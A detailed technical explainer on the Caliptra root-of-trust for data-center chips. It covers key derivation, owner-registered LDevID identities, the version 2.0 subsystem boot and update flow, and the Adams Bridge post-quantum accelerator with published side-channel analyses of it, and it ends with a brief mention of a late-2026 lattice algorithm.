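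All of this depends on a signal from the rest of the chip. CHIPS Alliance requires that whenever the chip enters a debug state, Caliptra also enter an insecure state and have its secrets cleared, but the chipmaker builds the circuits that control the signal. If those circuits opened a debug port elsewhere in the chip without changing the signal, Caliptra would still derive its usual keys and issue its usual certificates.

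### Secrets that survive an update

A key that changes with every firmware version is good for attestation but bad for storage, because data encrypted under a runtime alias secret would become unreadable after the next update. Caliptra 2.1 therefore has a separate series of secrets, called a key ladder, that depends on the firmware's security version number instead of its hash.

The ROM starts the ladder from the LDevID secret, the debug state and the lifecycle state. It then applies a one-way function repeatedly. The number of steps is the highest possible security version number minus the current one. If the highest number were 10, firmware with number 8 would receive the secret produced after two steps, and firmware with number 7 would receive the one produced after three.

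Newer firmware can take one more step to derive the older secret, so it can still decrypt old data. The step can't be reversed, so an attacker who reinstalls a vulnerable version can't get the secrets of the version that fixed it or decrypt its data.

The same rule applies to updates without a restart. If a chip boots firmware number 8, changes to 7 and returns to 8, it has only the secret for 7 until the next cold boot, because the older firmware could have left something behind that affects the newer firmware.

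### Why the owner gets a second identity

Everything so far depends on the UDS remaining secret, and the owner cannot check that it has. Someone at the factory may have copied it. An attacker who obtains the chip in transit has, in CHIPS Alliance's words, "essentially unlimited time" to disturb it electrically until it leaks a secret.

An attacker who steals a chip's UDS can imitate the chip. They can run the derivation on an ordinary computer without Caliptra, using the published hashes of approved firmware as inputs, and produce a valid certificate chain and a correct answer to any random number. A customer who relies on this attestation will send their data to the attacker. The chipmaker can't replace the UDS in a chip it has already delivered, and the IDevID certificate can't be renewed either.

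LDevID is meant to deal with this. When a new chip arrives, the owner takes these steps:

1. The owner asks the chip to program fresh field entropy, in what CHIPS Alliance calls a "clean room environment". The chip should mix a value from the owner with a random number of its own and burn the result into its fuses.
2. The owner resets the chip, which then derives a new LDevID.
3. The owner records the new LDevID public key in a register of trusted chips.
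4. From then on, the owner accepts an attestation from that chip only if its chain contains the registered key.

An attacker who copied the UDS before delivery can compute the IDevID key but cannot compute the registered LDevID key without the field entropy. The fourth step is essential because the attacker can use the stolen IDevID key to create a valid signature on a certificate for any other LDevID. An owner who checks only that IDevID signed the LDevID certificate therefore gains nothing from the field entropy.

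The protection also requires that the attacker can't read the fuses once the chip is in the owner's building, and that only the owner can program them. CHIPS Alliance lets the chipmaker decide how the chip checks who is trying to program the fuses. Without such a check, an attacker could use up the slots or change the LDevID so that it no longer matches the register.

Programming field entropy is optional. If the fuses are blank, the ROM uses their blank value, and LDevID is no weaker than IDevID because it still depends on the UDS.

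### Two slots or four

The version 2.0 specification is inconsistent about how many times an owner can do this. One passage describes the field entropy as four 8-byte slots and another as two 16-byte slots. Both add up to 32 bytes, which matches the 256 bits in the list of fuses.

Version 2.x almost certainly has four field-entropy slots in subsystem mode, where Caliptra controls the boot. The ROM specification for version 2.1 has a command that erases field entropy, with a separate flag for each of four partitions. The draft that gives two slots in both passages also has a 384-bit UDS seed in places, the size used in version 1.x, so the figure of two is probably left over from older text.

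Slot size also affects security. All the slots enter the derivation, but owners may program as few as they like, and one 8-byte slot holds 64 random bits, or about 18 billion billion possibilities. An attacker who has the UDS and the shared decryption key could try them one by one until the resulting public key matched the owner's LDevID. That would take an enormous amount of computation, but CHIPS Alliance assumes in its threat model that anything below 128 bits provides no security. By this standard, an owner should fill at least two of the four slots on arrival. Filling only two leaves enough for one more refresh at full strength.

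### Cases that field entropy does not cover

Field entropy protects only against an attacker who is absent when the owner registers the chip. An attacker who has the UDS and controls the network between the new chip and the owner's registration server can make up some field entropy, derive an LDevID from it and sign the certificate with the stolen IDevID key. The server receives a valid certificate and from then on treats the attacker's key as the chip's. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on IDevID alone during registration, and to design the procedure so that a remote attacker can't get between the chip and the server. An owner could do this with a direct cable to the machine.

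There is a second gap when a chip leaves the data center, for example for repair by the manufacturer. Its fuses now contain the field entropy as well as the UDS seed, and someone who copies both can compute the registered LDevID. When the chip returns, the owner would have to treat it as new, program another field entropy slot and replace the old entry in the register, which is possible only while there are empty slots.

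Caliptra also has no service for revoking an LDevID certificate, and the certificate doesn't expire for almost 8,000 years. An owner who wants to stop trusting one chip can delete its entry from the register. Anyone without access to the register has to wait for the chipmaker, or another signer higher in the chain, to revoke a certificate there.

A second-hand chip may have no unused slots of field entropy. Its identity still works, but a previous owner or repairer may have copied all of the inputs used to create it. Version 2.1 can erase the UDS or individual slots of field entropy by setting every bit to one, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes this kind of erasure for chips at the end of their service. Erasing the field entropy gives the next owner a different LDevID, but not a secret one, because the contents of an erased slot are publicly known. Erasing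 the UDS permanently destroys the chip's original identity.

A cloud provider's customers gain the least. A customer who follows the certificates up to the chipmaker cannot tell the registered LDevID from another one signed with the same IDevID key, so an attacker with a stolen UDS can still deceive that customer. The cloud provider could solve this by publishing its register or by signing the LDevID keys itself, but the customer would then have to trust the provider, which confidential computing is supposed to keep out.

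The owner still has to trust the chipmaker, which supplies the function that programs the field entropy. The owner cannot confirm that this function used a random number or that it kept no copy. LDevID is therefore a good defence against thieves who copied the factory's secrets, but a poor one against a dishonest chipmaker.

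## Version 2.0: from recording the boot to controlling it

Version 2.0 lets Caliptra block a chip's firmware from running as well as record it. Chipmakers can still use Caliptra in passive mode, as in version 1.x, or build in a larger design called the Caliptra subsystem. In the subsystem, Caliptra checks the first firmware for the rest of the chip and doesn't let it run if the check fails.

| Version | Date on the project's roadmap | Date of the specification | Role in the boot | Algorithms | Bus | Main additions |
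|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | March 2024 | Records | SHA-2, HMAC, elliptic-curve signatures, LMS in software | APB | Identity, measurement, attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | – | Records | Faster elliptic-curve and LMS hardware | APB | LMS signature checks for the rest of the chip |
| 1.2 | No date, no new RTL | – | Records, and can compare hashes with a signed list | As 1.1 | APB | Signed list of approved firmware |
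| 2.0 | April 2025 | July 2025 | Records or controls, depending on the mode | Adds ML-DSA, elliptic-curve key exchange, 512-bit HMAC | AXI | Subsystem, cryptographic services for the rest of the chip |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | Draft | As 2.0 | Adds ML-KEM | AXI | Key management for storage drives |

The dates for version 2.0 differ because the project finishes the parts of a release at different times. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) scheduled the RTL design freeze for October 2024 and the verified RTL freeze for February 2025, with the firmware and final specification to follow together a little later. The roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slide deck lists a single month for each release as a whole. It lists September 2025 for version 2.1, but CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced that version's RTL on October 15.

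As of May 2026, the latest version listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* was 2.1. Version 2.2, which was in development, adds USB 2.0 as another way to load firmware. CHIPS Alliance scheduled a talk about version 2.2 for the October 2026 summit.

Version 1.0 hardware can run the 1.2 firmware, so a chipmaker can add the signed list of approved firmware to chips already in servers, but version 2.0 needs new circuits.

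### Two modes, chosen when the chip is built

A chipmaker has to choose passive or subsystem mode before manufacture. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) requires a setting in the RTL build to enable the subsystem features, so a firmware update can't convert a passive chip later.

In passive mode, as in version 1.x, the chipmaker's own ROM and security controller run the boot. In subsystem mode, most of that work moves to the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), a second small processor beside the Caliptra core. The MCU runs the chipmaker's firmware only after Caliptra has approved it.

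### A boot in subsystem mode

The firmware typically comes from the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer on the motherboard that operators use to manage the server. The BMC sends it to the chip over a two-wire bus called I3C. Under version 2.0, the boot goes as follows:

1. The MCU's ROM, which the chipmaker supplies, starts the fuse controller and other basic parts of the chip. It then releases Caliptra from reset.
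2. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses directly. The MCU's ROM copies the remaining fuse values into Caliptra's registers and sets the "done" bit.
3. Caliptra's ROM tests its cryptographic engines, derives the first identity keys and signals over I3C that it is ready for an image.
4. The BMC sends Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra's ROM copies it into the mailbox memory, authenticates it, measures it and starts it.
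5. Caliptra's runtime firmware requests the next image, the SoC manifest. This is a signed list of the firmware that the chip may run, with a hash for each image. Caliptra checks the signature, measures the manifest and keeps the information it needs in its own memory.
6. The BMC sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it into the MCU's memory, which the MCU can't access yet. It then reads the firmware back, hashes it and compares the hash with the one in the manifest.
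7. If the hashes match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit. The MCU's ROM has been waiting for this and now jumps to the new firmware.
8. The MCU's firmware fetches the remaining images, such as firmware for other controllers in the chip, and asks Caliptra to authorise each one. Caliptra checks the image's hash against the manifest and sets a go bit for that image.

Step 6 closes the main gap in passive mode, at least for the MCU's firmware. In the earlier toy example, a compromised stage reported 58 for an altered program whose measurement was 59. In the subsystem, Caliptra reads the altered program from memory itself instead of relying on a report. It computes 59, finds 58 in the manifest and leaves the go bit at 0, so the MCU stays in its ROM and the rest of the chip gets no firmware.

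It also makes an interposer on the motherboard less useful. An attacker can still replace an image on its way from the BMC, but Caliptra checks the image after it arrives inside the chip.

Caliptra's ROM begins even an ordinary boot by reporting that the chip is in recovery mode. The BMC then writes the image in pieces of up to 256 bytes, so a firmware bundle that filled version 2.0's 256 KiB mailbox would take 1,024 transfers. If the chip's buffer is full, the chip rejects the next piece and the BMC must resend it. One advantage of booting this way is that every normal start also tests the recovery path.

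The MCU's ROM may have to load some code or settings, such as a patch from the fuses, before Caliptra's firmware arrives. It must send Caliptra a measurement of each, and version 1.x's limit of eight measurements still applies.

Some chips keep data about their physical characteristics in outside storage and need it before Caliptra can derive its keys. As an optional step, CHIPS Alliance allows one such data image before the firmware and requires Caliptra to hash it into PCR0. According to a note in the July 2025 specification, the project was still analysing the security of this step and might remove it.

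Many large processors consist of several smaller dies, called chiplets. The MCU on the main chiplet can take the BMC's place and send the other chiplets their firmware, using the same protocol over the links between chiplets.

### The parts around the core

Caliptra can check images itself because it now has a direct memory access (DMA) engine, which lets it start transfers on the chip's bus. It uses the engine to read images from the I3C interface, load the MCU's memory and hash its contents.

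Caliptra could not start transfers in version 1.x, and the DMA engine removes the protection this gave. In subsystem mode, an attacker who took over Caliptra's firmware could reach any address the bus allows Caliptra to use. The engine's requests carry their own tag, so the chipmaker can limit them to the few addresses Caliptra needs. Customers must trust the chipmaker to set these limits correctly.

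The fuse controller manages the chip's one-time-programmable memory, and chipmakers can add their own fuses. Together, the controller and the DMA engine allow a safer way to create the UDS. At the factory, Caliptra's ROM can take a 512-bit seed from Caliptra's random number generator and write it to the fuse controller, so nobody outside the chip has to generate or handle the seed. Chipmakers may still supply a seed from outside, and the certificate fields that CHIPS Alliance defines don't show which method the factory used.

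The life-cycle controller tracks whether the chip is in manufacturing, in production or at the end of its service, and passes this state to the rest of the chip. Caliptra 1.x relied on each chipmaker's own circuits for this. The shared controller is open to inspection, but chipmakers can still decide which of their debug features each debug level opens, and they choose the keys that unlock debugging.

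Another block, the Manufacturer Control Interface (MCI), connects the MCU to the rest of the subsystem. It contains the logic for the go bits and for resetting the MCU.

To use the Caliptra trademark for a subsystem, a chipmaker must include the core, the MCU, the MCI, the I3C interface and both controllers unchanged. The chipmaker supplies the memories and replaces the reference design's bus with its own. Caliptra receives the bytes it hashes over that bus, so if the bus delivered different bytes to Caliptra and to the MCU, the check would be useless, even with every published block unchanged.

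### What the MCU may do

The MCU takes over much of the work of the chipmaker's former security controller. Its firmware can set up the chip, control resets, enforce security policies and configure the circuits that detect electrical attacks. It also communicates with the BMC over several message protocols. The code for these protocols processes input from outside the chip, so it is a likely place for vulnerabilities.

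The project therefore put all the cryptographic engines and the key vault in the Caliptra core rather than the MCU. If the MCU's firmware needs to encrypt or sign something, it sends Caliptra a mailbox command. Caliptra can also hold keys for the MCU in an encrypted part of its data memory, and the MCU refers to each key by a handle. As with the key vault, an attacker who takes over the MCU may be able to use these keys but shouldn't be able to copy them.

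The MCU also has some protection against faults in its own programs. Its VeeR processor core has a restricted user mode and physical memory protection, which limits the addresses a program can use. CHIPS Alliance reported in January 2025 that Antmicro, an engineering company, had implemented both features in VeeR EL2 and tested them with Tock, an open-source operating system for small devices. The Caliptra project's development kit for the MCU includes Tock and a reference ROM written in Rust.

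But the only parts that must stay unchanged under the trademark are hardware. So a chipmaker can write its own MCU firmware, and customers may never see the source code.

### Update and recovery in NIST's terms

NIST SP 800-193 has a separate root of trust for each of its three functions:

- The root of trust for detection finds corrupted firmware and critical data.
- The root of trust for update authenticates new firmware and changes to critical data.
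- The root of trust for recovery restores them after corruption, or when an administrator asks for it.

On its own, the Caliptra core can detect corruption only in its own firmware, but it also provides measurements that the rest of the chip can use for detection. The subsystem adds the roots of trust for update and recovery.

To update its firmware on a running server, the MCU receives the new image, and a new manifest if there is one, and puts the image in staging memory. Caliptra hashes it there and compares the hash with the manifest. When the command to activate the update arrives, Caliptra clears the go bit. The hardware then signals the MCU to finish its current work, waits for a response and resets it. Caliptra copies the image into the MCU's memory and sets the go bit, and the MCU restarts with the new firmware. The MCU is unavailable only between the reset and the restart, when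 the chip has to hold any requests to it.

The old MCU firmware takes part in its own replacement, so an attacker who controls it could apparently delay the update by not answering the reset request. The attacker might also be able to change the staged image after Caliptra has hashed it, since the published steps don't include a second hash after the copying. The chipmaker can prevent this by locking the staging memory, or Caliptra's firmware could repeat the check. CHIPS Alliance recommends putting the staging memory's address in the signed manifest so that the MCU can't choose it freely.

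Other components of the chip can update in a similar way. Caliptra compares the new images with the running ones and sets go bits only for those that changed. Cloud providers want to install updates without disturbing customers' virtual machines, so Caliptra checks all the images in advance, and only the final switch has to be fast.

Recovery uses the same connection as an ordinary boot. If the stored firmware is corrupt, the BMC can send a good copy over I3C, and Caliptra checks it like any other image. Under version 1.x, the chipmaker had to design this path. Caliptra still has no spare copy, so the server can recover only if the BMC has one. An attacker who controls the BMC or cuts the I3C wires can keep the server from starting, but can't get unsigned firmware past Caliptra this way. A minimum version number in the fuses also lets Caliptra reject old manifests.

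Subsystem mode makes the server less reliable. If Caliptra fails in a passive-mode chip, the chipmaker may let the server start without attestation. In subsystem mode, the MCU can't get its firmware without Caliptra, so the same failure should stop the server from starting.

### Where Caliptra's control ends

The published hardware enforces Caliptra's decision only for the MCU's memory. For the other processors in the chip, CHIPS Alliance only recommends ways to enforce it. Each go bit drives a wire, which the chipmaker can connect so that the hardware prevents a processor from running its firmware until Caliptra approves that firmware. But CHIPS Alliance also allows designs in which the MCU's firmware reads Caliptra's decision and acts on it. In such a design, an attacker who controls the MCU could start firmware that Caliptra has rejected or never checked.

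A customer would therefore need to know how the chipmaker connected these wires, and the published design can't answer that.

The MCU's ROM is the other large exception. It is part of the silicon and runs before Caliptra has any firmware. A faulty or malicious ROM could ignore the go bit and jump to other code. The ROM also gives Caliptra the fuse values that aren't secret, which seem to include the hash of the chipmaker's public key. If that hash were false, Caliptra could accept firmware signed by the wrong company, but PCR0 would contain the false hash, so a remote party could notice it. Chipmakers that want US government certification for the cryptographic module have to copy the key hash with a hardware circuit instead.

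Even when everything works, Caliptra enforces a manifest signed by the chipmaker, so it doesn't protect customers from harmful firmware that the chipmaker has approved. Customers do get better evidence than in passive mode, because Caliptra measures the MCU's firmware itself. A cloud provider that owns the chip may be able to veto firmware for the rest of the chip, whereas in version 1.x its veto covered only Caliptra's firmware. Caliptra verifies the manifest with keys from its own firmware bundle, which can hold the owner's keys as well as the chipmaker's, and CHIPS Alliance includes "owner-endorsed code integrity" among the subsystem's features.

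### Is it still a minimal block?

Version 2.x is much larger than the "very clean and lean" block that Microsoft's Kelly called for in 2022. The core's ROM has doubled from 48 to 96 KiB. Its instruction memory, data memory and mailbox have each doubled to 256 KiB, although version 2.1 cuts the mailbox to 16 KiB in subsystem mode. The subsystem adds two controllers, an external interface and a second processor with its own ROM and firmware.

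*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, Microsoft, 2025) puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. About 62% of them, or roughly a million, are for cryptography and for storing and moving keys. The project's list of target devices now also includes hard drives, memory modules and power supplies.

The designers reply that the core and the subsystem are separate. CHIPS Alliance still describes Caliptra's scope as "deliberately minimalistic" and keeps update and recovery outside the core. It presents the subsystem as a way to reduce the work of building Caliptra into a chip. Under version 1.x, each chipmaker had to provide its own security controller and logic for fuses and life-cycle states, so the chip already contained that complexity in a private design. A shared design lets outsiders inspect it and keeps each company from making the same mistakes.

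This is a good argument for the fuse and life-cycle controllers, which a data-center processor needs in some form anyway. It is weaker for the core, which now provides encryption, key exchange and random numbers to the rest of the chip. Version 2.1 adds key management for storage drives. These functions are useful, but they're the sort of addition that Kelly warned about. They share a processor with the firmware that signs attestations, so a bug in any of them could affect the core's original job.

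Some of the growth would have happened without the subsystem, because a core that handles both ML-DSA and elliptic-curve signatures needs more memory even if it only measures and attests. An ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes and its public key takes 2,592, while an elliptic-curve signature and public key take 96 bytes each.

The documentation has lagged behind the larger design. The fuse table in the version 2.0 specification still has a note that it needs updating for 2.0 and the subsystem.

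### What a passive chip gains from 2.0

A chipmaker that already has a security controller may prefer to keep passive mode, which provides the new core without control over the boot. Caliptra's firmware and the certificates that a remote party checks can both carry ML-DSA signatures in addition to elliptic-curve ones. The chip can also use Caliptra's new mailbox commands for encryption and key exchange. These are slow compared with dedicated hardware but fast enough to set up a secure connection. Memory protection in Caliptra's own processor can limit the effects of some firmware bugs.

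A chipmaker moving to version 2.0 has to connect Caliptra to an AXI bus instead of the older APB. The chip also loses direct access to the SHA engine that it could use in version 1.x to hash its firmware. Only Caliptra can now use this engine directly, so the chip has to hash large images with its own hardware or send the data through the mailbox.

Manufacturing a passive chip still follows the 1.x rules, so the chipmaker provides the UDS seed from outside Caliptra. Caliptra also still can't check the measurements it receives from the chipmaker's code. The main reason to upgrade is therefore protection against quantum computers, which depends on Adams Bridge, a new accelerator in the core.

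## Adams Bridge: post-quantum cryptography and attacks on its hardware

An elliptic-curve signature is secure only as long as nobody can compute the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do this with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a machine yet, but a processor made today may run for many years, and its owner can't replace the ROM or the circuits that check and create signatures.

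Such a machine would allow two attacks on Caliptra. An attacker could compute the chipmaker's private signing key and use it to sign malicious firmware, which the ROM would accept. Or the attacker could take the public key from a chip's certificate, compute the private key and impersonate the chip from anywhere. Adding a new algorithm through a firmware update would not prevent either attack, because the ROM would still accept the forged firmware and the chip could certify a new key only by signing it with an old one.

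*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) calls the transition to post-quantum cryptography especially urgent for firmware, because firmware lasts a long time and is difficult to update. US rules for national security systems require quantum-resistant algorithms in new products from January 1, 2027, with some exceptions (quoted in Saarinen, 2025, *Why "Adams Bridge" Leaks*). NIST, the US standards agency, will deprecate elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*) and disallow it after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

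### What each version protects

Version 1.x can stop only the forged firmware, and only if the chipmaker has set the fuse that requires a hash-based LMS signature. The chip's identity keys all use P-384, a 384-bit elliptic curve.

LMS would be a poor choice for those identity keys. An LMS private key consists of many one-time keys, and anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same one-time key may be able to forge a signature on a third. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection* lists, for comparison, a variant with 32,768 one-time keys. A chipmaker that signs a few firmware releases a year can easily keep count of the keys it has used, but Caliptra recomputes its keys at every cold boot and has nowhere to store a count.

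Version 2.0 therefore added ML-DSA-87 for signatures, and version 2.1 added ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange. Each is the strongest standard variant of its algorithm. CHIPS Alliance supports only ML-DSA-87 because US rules for national security systems allow no weaker variant, and it chose ML-KEM-1024 for the same reason. The immediate use for ML-KEM is OCP LOCK, a scheme for managing the keys of self-encrypting storage drives, according to a talk abstract from ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules. An operator who can prove that a drive's key is gone can reuse the drive instead of shredding it.

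Caliptra 2.x uses post-quantum signatures alongside classical ones for both its firmware and its certificates. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives regulation as the reason for keeping the classical algorithms during the transition. Using both also protects against flaws in ML-DSA, which is much newer than elliptic-curve cryptography. If someone finds a way to break ML-DSA on an ordinary computer, an attacker still has to break P-384. This protection works only if the verifier requires both signatures. The ROM requires both for firmware, but a remote party chooses which signatures on an attestation to check.

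### How ML-DSA signs

An ML-DSA-87 private key consists mainly of two lists of polynomials, s1 and s2. Each polynomial has 256 coefficients, and in a private key these are all whole numbers from −2 to 2. The public key comes from the formula

t = A·s1 + s2

where A is a public grid of polynomials. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 8,380,417. Without s2, anyone could solve for s1 with school algebra. The small errors that s2 adds turn this into a problem about lattices, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, even with a quantum computer.

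To sign a message, the chip creates a temporary secret y, derives a challenge c from the message and y, and computes

z = y + c·s1

The signature contains z and enough information to reconstruct c. The chip uses y to hide s1, but some values of z would still reveal a little about s1. The chip discards those values and starts again with a new y. About 26% of attempts succeed, so a signature takes about four attempts on average, and roughly one signature in a hundred takes 16 or more.

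ML-KEM uses the same kind of mathematics with a smaller divisor, 3,329. One party uses the other's public key to create a 1,568-byte message, and both end up with the same 32-byte secret.

### The number-theoretic transform

Much of the work in both algorithms is multiplying polynomials. The direct method multiplies each of 256 coefficients by each of 256 others, which takes 65,536 multiplications. The number-theoretic transform (NTT) is a shortcut, and small polynomials are enough to show the idea:

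(2 + 3x)(1 + 4x) = 2 + 11x + 12x²

One can set x to 0, 1 and 2 instead of multiplying this out. The first polynomial has the values 2, 5 and 8, and the second has 1, 5 and 9. Multiplying them in pairs gives 2, 25 and 72. The only polynomial of degree two or lower with these three values is 2 + 11x + 12x².

The NTT does this with 256 specially chosen points. For ML-DSA, it computes all the values in eight layers of 128 steps called butterflies, each with one multiplication. Two transforms, 256 multiplications of paired values and one inverse transform take 3,328 multiplications in total, about a twentieth as many as the direct method.

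Adams Bridge is the circuit that does this work in Caliptra. *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, by Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a single pipeline in which ML-DSA and ML-KEM share the NTT engine, the hashing core and the circuits that produce random polynomials. ML-KEM needs only seven NTT layers, and its coefficients have 12 bits, compared with 23 for ML-DSA. In the 2024 version, the NTT engine handled four coefficients per clock cycle and two layers at a time, so a polynomial passed through it four times. The butterfly circuits also did the multiplications in pairs, which saved more area.

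The Adams Bridge accelerator follows a fixed sequence of steps and contains no processor. Firmware can decide when to use the accelerator and can check its results, but can't change how it computes them.

### Speed and area

The designers report these times for a 5-nanometre process at 600 MHz:

| Algorithm | Operation | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-87 | Generate a key pair | 26 |
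| ML-DSA-87 | Sign | 61 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Verify | 31 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Generate a key pair | 11 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Create a shared secret | 14 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Recover the shared secret | 20 |

The signing time is a best case because it matches the time for a signature that succeeds on the first attempt. Saarinen measured an average of 139,150 clock cycles for signing in simulation, which is 232 microseconds at 600 MHz.

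Even so, Adams Bridge is much faster than Caliptra's elliptic-curve engine. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut report that at 400 MHz it is 46 times as fast at key generation, 5 times as fast at signing and 53 times as fast at verification. The 11 elliptic-curve operations in a cold boot take about 28 milliseconds in version 1.1. The same number of ML-DSA operations would take about 1.4 milliseconds on average, so the second set of signatures adds little to the boot time, apart from the time needed to move the larger keys and signatures.

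ML-DSA's private keys are nearly 5,000 bytes each, too large for the key vault, so Caliptra stores a short seed there instead. Adams Bridge regenerates the private key from the seed before signing.

The protected accelerator takes up 0.1096 square millimetres at 5 nanometres, according to CHIPS Alliance. This is about 3.4 times the area of the elliptic-curve engine. Most of the accelerator's area is used for protection against power analysis, which makes the design about six times larger.

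### Hiding the secret from a power meter

A circuit's power draw varies slightly with the numbers it processes, so an attacker who records it many times can use statistics to recover a secret, even if the algorithm is mathematically sound.

Adams Bridge has two main defences, masking and shuffling. Masking splits a secret number into two random shares. For example, if numbers are added and only the remainder after division by 17 is kept, the secret 5 could be split into 12 and 10, because 22 leaves a remainder of 5. The next time, it could be split into 3 and 2. Each share on its own is random, so the power drawn while processing it reveals nothing about the secret.

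Some calculations can be done on each share separately. To multiply the secret by 3, the circuit multiplies each share by 3, which gives 2 and 13. They add up to 15, the right answer. Other steps need both shares at once, so the circuit needs extra logic and fresh random numbers to keep the shares from leaking together.

Shuffling takes fewer resources. The circuit does the same calculations in a random order, so an attacker doesn't know which moment in a recording belongs to which coefficient. The recordings still contain information about the secret, though, and an attacker can make up for the uncertainty by collecting more of them.

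The designers mask the pairwise multiplications and the first stage of the inverse NTT, and use only shuffling for the later stages. The masked design takes 37% longer to sign with ML-DSA and 10% longer to run ML-KEM.

### The attack on the 2024 design

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported the first power-analysis attack on Adams Bridge in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* in January 2025, before these defences were in place. (Merve Karabulut, at Florida Atlantic University, is a different person from Emre Karabulut, who helped design Adams Bridge.) They tested a version from late October 2024 on an Artix-7 FPGA, a chip that can be configured to behave like another circuit.

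The attack targeted the product of the secret s1 and the challenge c. Anyone can compute c from the signature, so an attacker knows one of the two numbers in each multiplication. The circuit then computed the product's remainder with a method designed for ML-DSA's particular divisor, and the intermediate results leaked. Caliptra clears the accelerator's registers after each operation as a security measure, but this made the leak worse because the attacker knew what the registers contained before the next operation.

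The attack needed about 10,000 recordings, compared with 66,000 and 70,000 in the comparable earlier attacks that the paper lists. The paper demonstrates recovering some coefficients of the key, with a stated success rate of 99.99%, and gives only an argument for how the rest would follow, though its abstract says the attack extracts Caliptra's secret keys. As the paper acknowledges, the version tested had neither masking nor shuffling, and its documentation didn't claim that it could resist such attacks.

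The attack also needs many signatures on different data, which not all of Caliptra's keys produce. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh consider an attacker who keeps loading different firmware so that Caliptra signs different certificates. But the ROM accepts only firmware that the chipmaker has signed, and there won't be thousands of versions of it. The permanent identity key is even harder to attack this way, since it signs little besides the LDevID certificate.

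The attestation key looks more exposed, because it signs a new random number for every request. A person with physical access to a server could request thousands of attestations while the server ran approved firmware. If they extracted the key, they could produce valid attestations for that firmware on another computer. A customer who also checked the P-384 signature would be safe unless the attacker extracted the P-384 key too.

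### Saarinen's assessment

Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, examined the May 2025 version of Adams Bridge, which had masking and shuffling. He simulated the circuit from the public RTL and counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle, as a substitute for measuring power. The usual test for leakage compares recordings made with a fixed secret to recordings made with random secrets. It produces a statistic called t, and a value above 4.5 or below -4.5 counts as a sign of leakage.

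The largest value in 11,000 simulated recordings was 185.5. It occurred at the start of signing, when the accelerator unpacks the secret key, because the key isn't masked at that point. Smaller peaks, between 54 and 81, occurred in the multiplication and NTT circuits, which are supposed to be masked. Saarinen suspected bugs there.

A simulation has no electrical noise, so these values would be much lower on a real chip. Saarinen didn't recover a key and said that leakage alone doesn't mean an efficient attack exists. Adams Bridge moves many bits at once, which makes it hard to learn much about any one of them, and he thought this might protect it from attack in practice.

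He also found a problem with signature verification, which involves no secret. To make the result harder to falsify with an electrical fault, Adams Bridge returns a 64-byte value instead of a yes or no, and firmware compares it with part of the signature. For some malformed signatures, the accelerator stopped early and returned 64 zero bytes, so a forged signature with zeros in that part would have matched.

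The project had already added a check for this to the firmware in March 2025, but the hardware documentation didn't mention the rule. In May, Caliptra's security team told Saarinen that it would add the rule there, as it already had in the ROM and firmware documentation. He objected that an electrical fault could defeat the new check too, but he couldn't test this because the firmware was unfinished. The hardware fix would have been cleaner, but outsiders can read a firmware check, and a chipmaker can add it late, as long as the ROM isn't yet in silicon.

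### What changed in version 2.1

The designers haven't answered Saarinen's leakage findings point by point, but they defend the design in their slides on version 2.1. They replaced the reduction circuit and removed the conversions between two forms of masking, which had taken up area and time. They then tested the pairwise multiplications and the inverse NTT, for both algorithms, with one million recordings from an FPGA. A slide titled "Adam's Bridge is Secure" shows that the t values stayed within 4.5.

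That is good evidence for the steps they tested, including the one Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked. It doesn't cover the unpacking of the secret key, where Saarinen found the largest leak. The slides list the same masked operations as before, so the key is probably still unmasked there. Key generation had no masking in the version Saarinen examined. The designers argued that an attacker can't vary its inputs in the way this kind of attack requires. But other kinds of attack exist, and the slides mention cases in which a single recording was enough to extract a secret from other implementations.

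Several 2026 papers criticise the decision to mask only part of the calculation. After the first stage of the inverse NTT, the circuit combines the two shares into one unmasked value. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) calculates that the protection of each later layer then amounts to 64 possible orders. *Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026) belongs to a series of five papers, one of which reports full key recovery. That attack used assumed noise levels, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement on a chip. According to *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026), the designers consider at least some of the places flagged by such analyses to be deliberate trade-offs.

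Masking everything would make an already large circuit larger, though better masking might limit the increase. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2026), in *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA*, propose a reduction circuit that uses 86.7% less of an FPGA's basic logic than Caliptra's and is 12 times faster. Their own test with over a million recordings found no leakage of the kind this masking should prevent.

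Version 2.1 appears to have fixed the weakness behind the only attack measured on hardware, but it isn't masked from end to end. Chips already built with the version 2.0 circuit can't get the improvements. An FPGA test can't establish how much a finished processor leaks.

### The cryptography news of late 2026

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some problems on module lattices, on which both ML-DSA and ML-KEM depend. This result concerns the mathematics rather than the circuit discussed above. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed it on November 30.

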